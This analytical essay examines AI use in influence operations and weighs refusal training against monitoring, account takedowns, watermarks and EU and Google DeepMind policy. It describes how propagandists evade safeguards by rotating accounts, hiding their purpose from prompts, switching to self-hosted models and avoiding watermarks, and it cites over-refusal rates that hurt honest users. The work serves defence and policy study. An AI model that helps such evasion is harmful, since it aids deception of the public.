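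The Bangladesh case is harder to reconcile with the laboratory results. One person wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts per run. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, consistent with about a hundred runs. In Anthropic's election tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests. Anthropic hasn't published the program's prompts, so it isn't clear how much they revealed about their purpose or why Claude complied.

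We can't calculate a refusal rate for real campaigns from the table, because a propagandist who gave up after a first refusal would not appear in it, and because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, not typical ones.

The French agency's campaign shows that producing a lot of text achieves little by itself. Its network published at least 8,913 articles. Assuming half an hour per article, a person would need about 4,450 hours to rewrite them all, or more than two years of full-time work, and any realistic assumption would still make it a lot of writing. The network also had 70 accounts on X to promote the sites and more than 250 to comment, but Anthropic found little engagement from real people. The operation might have built an audience later if Anthropic had not disrupted it early.

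### Campaigns that run their own models

CopyCop, the Russian network described earlier that used altered Llama models, is the best-documented case of a campaign running models on private machines. It publishes through websites that imitate local news outlets and political organisations. Recorded Future has connected it to DCWeekly, an older site that used one of OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. People around the network had therefore apparently tried a hosted model before turning to their own. Refusals, account bans or fear of exposure could each explain the change.

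*Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared the propaganda site DCWeekly before and after it adopted AI. After adopting AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This fits the cost model well, since AI made the site more productive without making its articles less convincing. But a comparison over time can't rule out the effects of other changes at the site, such as new staff or a larger budget. Like other survey experiments, this one also couldn't show that the extra articles reached more readers.

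None of these campaigns is known to have used a base model. DeepSeek-R1 is a tuned model, and CopyCop's altered Llamas very likely are too, since some published articles contained the models' comments to the operator. Qwen2.5 comes in both base and tuned versions, and in its account of the Chinese reports, OpenAI doesn't specify which one the teams tried. The tasks in these reports, such as polishing a memo or writing a pitch to an editor, suit tuned models much better.

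Operators also combine models and switch accounts. A Russian user who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and posted an image on Facebook that seemed to come from Gemini. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that came back after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier, and that also used other companies' tools to make videos. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A refusal or a ban is just another nuisance to people who already use several tools and many disposable accounts.

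### What decides how many people see a post

One of the Russian operations in OpenAI's February report comes close to a controlled experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account, with views ranging from 57 to over 150,000.

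The account behind the most popular tweet had over 600,000 followers, while the other had 827. The first had roughly 725 times as many followers and 2,600 times as many views. If views rose in proportion to followers, wording, timing and luck would account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. Two tweets are too few for a firm estimate, but both came from the same batch, so the model's writing ability can hardly explain the gap.

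The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like election interference in Africa, involving local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project under discussion had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. In Musser's midpoint case, a usable post costs 9.4 cents, so 100,000 posts would cost $9,400, or less than 2% of that budget. Even at several times that price, text would be a small part of such a campaign's spending.

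Placing articles in existing news outlets worked better than running fake accounts in two other February cases:

- One campaign defended a Russian man whom police in Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Its Facebook posts typically had fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites appear to have published some of its articles.
- Another placed articles on African news sites under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles and no credible evidence that he exists. Three of the campaign's four Facebook pages for which OpenAI gives figures had almost no followers.

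Both campaigns were rated at the low end of Category Four. Their operators sometimes removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, and a Ghanaian site published a sentence that this had garbled. Small outlets that need free copy may not check it closely.

Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the material by radio, satellite or global television. But these broadcasters already had audiences before their staff used Claude, and Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude. The one Sputnik Moldova Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views.

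### Were the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and most people saw few of them, so most additional stories would go unread. They also doubted that better quality would matter much, since forgers could already make convincing material and often chose not to. Personalised messages, they argued, would still have to reach the right people.

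The record so far largely supports them on quantity. Graphika, a social media analysis company, reported in November 2025 that influence operations were using AI to produce more material, much of it low quality and with little organic reach. The 8,913 articles and 50,000 posts fit this pattern.

Their argument about quality looks weaker after the Iranian case, where fluent English helped fake journalists get articles past editors. Editors limit the supply of such articles, and AI seems to have made it easier to get past them. The effect was still modest, because readers largely ignored the published articles.

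Counting views can also miss the most worrying uses of personalisation. The network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read roughly 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts weren't aware the account was AI-assisted. The campaign rates only Category Two, but a trusted friend may be much more persuasive than a stranger's post, and the conversation itself could be dangerous for someone in Iran.

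The ratings of OpenAI's cases have risen. None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, while several from 2026 scored 3 or more. The rise can't be attributed to better models, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and the highest-rated one relied mainly on hired researchers and a hoax. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

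Renée DiResta, a researcher on online manipulation, takes a similar position in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. None of the company reports measures opinion. The closest evidence they offer is a fact-check or an official denial, which shows that a story had spread far enough to worry someone, but not that people believed it.

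### The campaigns nobody sees

Because providers see only their own users, their reports would be full of hosted models even if most propagandists had abandoned them.

The size of the distortion depends on how much harder private campaigns are to catch:

true odds of hosted use = odds among known campaigns × (chance of catching a private one / chance of catching a hosted one)

We can't tell from the known cases which kind of model propagandists use most, because nobody knows what share of each kind of campaign investigators catch. As an invented example, suppose they catch 30% of campaigns that use hosted models and 3% of those that run their own, and that they have found nine of the first kind for every one of the second. Those nine would imply 30 hosted campaigns in total, and the one would imply about 33 of the other kind, so campaigns running their own models would slightly outnumber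 the rest.

The missing campaigns may also be more or less effective than the known ones. Operators who discuss their employer's plans with an American chatbot are probably less careful than average. More careful ones might reach more people, or they might find distribution just as hard. Outside investigators can still find a private campaign by its websites and accounts, as Recorded Future did with CopyCop. They also help with hosted campaigns. Anthropic began looking into the Central African operation after a tip from a project that tracks the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force.

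The companies often rely on the operators' own accounts of what happened after the chatbot wrote the text, and operators may exaggerate to impress their bosses. The Russians in the October case took credit for events they hadn't caused, according to NPR. The Turkish company's software recorded millions of views for one Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic couldn't check the figure. The Chinese user's claims about staff numbers and ruined dissidents deserve the same caution, although OpenAI matched some of them to real posts.

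OpenAI learned what happened to the Takaichi plan after ChatGPT refused to help only because the user later asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on it. If the user had polished the report with Qwen instead, OpenAI's records would have shown only a request and a refusal, and the refusal would have looked successful.

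## Is safety training worth having against disinformation, and what else works?

Safety training is probably worth having, but mostly because it protects ordinary users and deters casual troublemakers. It does much less to hinder organised campaigns. Measures against fake accounts look more promising against those campaigns, because they apply whether a chatbot, a base model or a hired writer wrote the text. Researchers mostly agree that refusals won't stop a determined propagandist, but they disagree about what developers should do instead.

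### A model can't see how people will use its text

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against relying on refusals in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024). They argue that whether a text is harmful usually depends on facts the model never receives. A phishing email, for example, might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, but an honest colleague could send the same email. The harm is in the attachment, which the scammer has no reason to give the model. A developer could be sure of preventing phishing only by training the model to refuse to write emails.

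The same reasoning applies to disinformation. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could have it summarise real news accurately and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much in total as false ones. The ratio probably reflects how many people saw each kind of post as well as how persuasive it was, but a propagandist cares about the total effect.

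They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. Many developers sensibly have their models refuse all nudes anyway, because this deprives honest users of fairly little, far less than refusing all news articles would.

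*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of these points but objects to the blanket conclusion. Some measures belong in the model and others in the service around it, and choosing between them takes judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call refusal training useless, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

The test results support both sides. Qwen3 and Gemini wrote misinformation for more than half of the NATO centre's prompts, but Anthropic's models refused nearly every task in a simulated influence campaign whose purpose was obvious. Refusals can work when the prompts reveal a propagandist's plan, but a careful propagandist will keep the plan out of the prompts.

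### Casual users

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Lazar, also make one of the best arguments for refusals in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. ("Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, which includes safety training.) They argue that refusals are pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because that person can get a model that doesn't refuse. But "regular people use products, not technologies", so a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people will probably just use a chatbot, which can refuse.

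A safeguard for these users doesn't have to be perfect. Narayanan and colleagues compare it to content moderation on social media, where one missed post usually does little harm, and contrast this with software security, where a single failure can expose everyone's data. If a chatbot writes a false story it should have refused to write, the developer can still find the user in the logs and close the account.

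A weakness in this argument is that people refused by a strict chatbot may not need to install software. Someone whom Claude refuses can try another company's chatbot, and some of those refuse far less. One company's refusals add much friction only if the other popular chatbots refuse too.

The benefit of safety training also depends on whether one counts people or posts. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who try to write disinformation with a chatbot are casual users, and refusals put off half of them. That stops nearly half of all the people who try, but if the other five write 90% of the posts, the number of posts falls by only 5%. These figures are invented, but an office with a daily quota can easily write a hundred times as much as someone with a grudge. Still, that 5% could include some very harmful posts, such as a false rumour about a classmate, which can do damage even if only thirty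 people see it.

### Combining refusals with monitoring

Propagandists who stay on a hosted service leave a record of their requests, which the provider can read while they are still building the campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor consider finding misuse this way far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can spend days reading hundreds of requests from one account and check whether the text later appeared on a network of fake accounts, while a model deciding whether to refuse has only the current conversation to go on.

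If each output has an independent chance λ of exposing the campaign, the chance that the provider discovers it within n outputs is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

If λ is 0.1%, the chance is 2% after 20 outputs, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. In practice it probably rises faster, because each request makes the earlier ones easier to interpret.

This also means refusals and monitoring can work against each other. If refusals drive a propagandist to a downloaded model after 20 requests, the provider has probably learned nothing and won't get another chance. A more compliant model might have kept the propagandist around long enough to be caught, but it would have helped with the campaign in the meantime. Some people come back after a refusal, like the user who planned the campaign against Takaichi, but nobody seems to have published how many leave.

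In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked. Companies' reports since then show that monitoring catches some campaigns, but can't show what share. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover companies that rent out access to open-weight models, but not a propagandist running a model on their own computer.

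### Restricting the release of models

If propagandists can avoid safeguards by downloading a model, one response is to stop developers from releasing such models. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposes limits on open-sourcing the most powerful models, so that malicious users can't remove the safeguards. It also proposes criminal penalties and efforts to make society harder to attack. On this view, other developers can't justify dropping their own safeguards by pointing to unguarded models.

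Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, likewise reject defeatism and argue that developers should take reasonable steps to reduce harm even though no step will be enough. But they see a collective action problem, because restrictions work only if nearly every developer adopts them, and each developer can win customers by being laxer than the rest. OpenAI, for example, once asked people to explain how they planned to use its models, but later switched to a faster, more automated sign-up. Restrictions can also concentrate power in a few companies.

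The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and colleagues argue that even a strictly enforced worldwide ban on new open models would leave propagandists with good enough models, because disinformation doesn't require the most advanced systems. OpenAI also expected propagandists to turn to open-source models if companies kept the best ones private. The objection seems right for short fake news, which GPT-3 could already write in 2020. Restrictions could matter more for future models that can run a whole campaign unsupervised.

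Developers could also withhold only their base models and release the tuned versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would barely slow propagandists, since permissive tuned models are easier to use and DeepSeek's base models are already public. It would also hinder researchers, who need base models to find out what post-training changes. For example, they had to test base models to discover that some refuse harmful requests.

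### Benefits for ordinary users

Most people who benefit from safety training never try to misuse a model. Narayanan and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could already do much of what people now use ChatGPT for, such as writing essays, but it would produce offensive stereotypes in response to innocent prompts. In 2022, Meta withdrew its Galactica model within days of release because it tended to write biased nonsense. Further training had largely solved this problem in ChatGPT, which came out a couple of weeks later.

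Developers can also train models to be more accurate. Goldstein and colleagues describe models that search the web for evidence and models trained with rewards for correct answers. Someone has to decide which answers count as correct, so these methods can build in that person's biases. But they can reduce the falsehoods people see in ordinary use.

This benefit could easily exceed any effect refusals have on propaganda. If a chatbot answers a million questions about the news each day, reducing its rate of false answers by one percentage point would prevent 10,000 false answers daily. That is more than the 8,913 articles on the French agency's network of fake news sites. Hardly anyone seems to have read those articles, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer and have some reason to trust it.

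A model's accuracy does little to stop deliberate misuse, and may even help it. Goldstein and colleagues note that successful influence operations usually build on something true, so an accurate model might persuade people better than one that often made false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, which fits this prediction.

### What refusals cost honest users

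Satirists, novelists and fact-checkers have honest uses for false news stories. A model that can't tell these users from propagandists will sometimes refuse their requests, acting as what Narayanan and Kapoor call "an overzealous censor".

How many honest users a model refuses for each propagandist it refuses depends on how rare propagandists are:

honest users refused per propagandist refused = f(1 − s) / (r × s)

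Here s is the share of requests that come from propagandists, r is the refusal rate for propagandists and f is the refusal rate for honest users. In the tests on LessWrong, chat models refused about 3% of harmless requests. If one request in 500 comes from a propagandist and the model refuses half of those, then with f at 3% it refuses about 30 honest requests for each propagandist request it refuses. With f at 10%, it refuses about 100.

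Good training can reduce the number of honest users refused. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 300 legitimate requests in Anthropic's election test appropriately, though with a sample of that size the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a model that also refused every propagandist would refuse about five honest users for every propagandist. The ratio would be worse for satirists and novelists, because the legitimate requests in the test included campaign material, which is probably easier to recognise as legitimate than a request for a fictional hoax.

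When a model refuses a request, the user can explain why they made it. A novelist may well get help by mentioning the novel, but a propagandist can also claim to be writing one. If the model accepts the explanation, the refusal has only made each of them write one more sentence.

The harm to researchers is more awkward because it weakens other defences. Detectors like Zellers and colleagues' need thousands of machine-written articles for training. Strict models would supply few of those articles, so a detector trained on them might be worst at recognising strict models' writing. Research teams can ask developers for special access or use a permissive model, but many novelists will do neither. If refusals deter casual propagandists, they presumably deter casual honest users too.

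### Stopping a campaign at four stages

Goldstein and colleagues based their account of possible defences on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They start from what has to happen for a language model to help a propagandist: someone has to build the model, the propagandist has to get access to it, and the text has to reach people and influence them. They judge each defence by whether it is technically possible, whether institutions could realistically adopt it, what harm it might do and how much it would help. None of the defences does well on all four criteria.

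| Stage | Possible measures | Effect on a campaign using a hosted model | Effect on one using a downloaded base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Filtering training text, watermarks | Worse text, or text that is easier to trace | Almost none if the model is already public |
| Access | Refusals, account bans, limits on release | More failed requests and a risk of discovery | Almost none if the model is already public |
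| Dissemination | Closing fake accounts, identity checks | Fewer people see the posts | The same |
| Belief | Media literacy, tools for checking claims | Fewer people believe them | The same |

Because a campaign has to get through all four stages, the effects of measures at each stage multiply. If each stage's measures cut the campaign's impact by 30% (an invented figure), 0.7⁴ or 24% of the impact would remain. For a campaign that runs a downloaded base model, only the last two reductions apply, so 0.7² or 49% would remain. Effort at the last two stages is therefore safer, because it reduces a campaign's impact whichever model the propagandist chose.

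Filtering the training text while building a model works much better for removing rare technical knowledge than for removing the ability to write news. Few-shot prompts widen this difference, because a base model can pick up the style of news writing from three articles but can't learn chemistry from three paragraphs if its training text left the subject out.

Narrower filtering might have some effect. According to Goldstein and colleagues, a model trained mainly on formal sources such as news and encyclopedias would be much worse at imitating how particular groups of people talk. This could hamper a campaign that poses as ordinary citizens, but it would not affect fake news articles, and it would also hamper novelists. Narayanan and colleagues similarly warn that changes to pretraining may be more robust than later training but could make models less capable at legitimate work.

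A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that shows which model wrote a text. In one common design, the program that picks tokens secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each step and slightly favours one half. Human text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If watermarked text uses it 60% of the time, a text of n tokens will on average exceed the human rate by

z = (0.6n − 0.5n) / (0.5√n) = 0.2√n

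standard deviations. For a 40-token post, z is about 1.3, and roughly one human post in ten would score that high by luck. For 400 tokens, or ten such posts, z is 4, and only about one human sample in 30,000 would. Goldstein and colleagues likewise doubted that anyone could trace individual posts but thought that large batches might be traceable. Someone who runs a base model privately, though, also chooses the program that picks the tokens, and has no reason to use one that adds a watermark.

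Researchers at Meta tried putting invisible marks in an image model's training data instead. They could identify the model's images even when only 1% of that data was marked. Text has much less room for such marks, so the method may not work for text.

**Dissemination.** A platform can close a fake account without knowing what wrote its posts. In the Takaichi case, losing almost 200 accounts seems to have hurt the campaign much more than ChatGPT's refusal did. In the cost model, too, targeting distribution can do more than refusals. If distributing a post costs three times as much as writing one by hand, or about $1.10, making distribution 2% more expensive would add 2.2 cents per post. That is more than the 1.8 cents that refusals could add when a decent open-weight model was available. The factor of three is a guess, but the conclusion would still hold with a much smaller factor if platforms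 could raise the cost of accounts by more than a few per cent.

Platforms could also require people to prove that they are human before posting. Goldstein and colleagues expect this to disrupt accounts that a program runs with little human help, such as one that posts harmless remarks every few hours while a person occasionally logs in to add something political. A well-funded organisation could get round the checks by hiring people to pass them. A fake account that passed could also seem more believable, and the checks threaten the anonymity that some honest users need.

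AI companies and platforms can find more disinformation accounts by sharing information. A platform that suspects a network of accounts could ask a model's provider whether the model had generated their posts. If it had, the provider could use the user's other outputs to help the platform find accounts it had missed. An exact search would miss posts that had been slightly edited, but looser matching can still work over a large batch of posts. This method doesn't help with encrypted services such as WhatsApp, platforms that won't cooperate, or text generated by a model running on a private machine.

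Government agencies and other organisations that invite public comments need defences too. In 2017, companies sent an American agency millions of comments on internet regulation under the names of real customers. The comments were mostly one text with synonyms swapped in, which made them fairly easy to connect. A language model could have varied them much more. News outlets that accept articles from strangers also need defences. A video call might have exposed some of the seven journalists whom the Iranian operators invented.

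Companies are developing signed records of who made an image or video and how. These records work poorly for text because anyone can copy the words without the record.

Goldstein and colleagues cite some evidence that media literacy lessons help people distinguish real news from fake. Lessons on checking claims should work equally well against human and machine writing, but lessons on spotting fake accounts may soon be outdated. They often teach people to look for repetition and a lack of personal detail, which models can avoid. Warning people that any account might be a bot could also backfire by giving them an excuse to dismiss anyone they disagree with.

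*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more generally that existing approaches focus on changing and restricting models, and that society also has to adapt to advanced AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) similarly favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so relying on keeping them from propagandists looks unreliable.

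Resilience is a reasonable priority for the same reason that the later stages are, but so far it is more of a research programme than a tested remedy. It also shifts the burden to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that everyone now has to change how they judge whether a picture or video is genuine. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden but know of no legal way to make them do so.

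### How the EU and Google DeepMind treat manipulation

Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to CSET, developers must always assess four risks from these models: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

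The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting what people believe or do, on a strategic scale, by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises conversations and undetectable influence. A chatbot that secretly argues politics with thousands of people fits this definition better than a base model that writes fake news.

A systemic risk under the AI Act also has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, and its articles were already nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. A developer could therefore argue that ordinary fake news falls outside the code's main concern. However, the code lists false content and threats to democratic processes among the examples developers should consider when looking for further risks. The European Partnership for Democracy's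 *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (September 2025) asked for wording that explicitly names threats to elections, including disinformation campaigns and messages that discourage voting.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the code exempts developers from protecting a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little. The commitment to apply safety measures has no such exemption, so a developer can't drop refusals just because DeepSeek's models are available.

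Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks in September 2025. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions, causing severe harm that wouldn't have happened without generative AI. To measure this, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model with less explicit instructions, or a comparison without AI. Like the EU's definition, the threshold is mostly about conversation, so a model could stay below it and still write fake news for anyone who asked.

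Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, partly because society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. It therefore relies on some of the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues consider neglected. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, objects that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

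Other companies' models affect that judgement. Google DeepMind decides whether a model has reached the threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, it reasons that releasing one more probably adds little risk. This is sound for a single release, and it is the same marginal reasoning that makes refusals look easy to avoid. If every developer reasoned this way, though, each could use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant companies provide similar protection.
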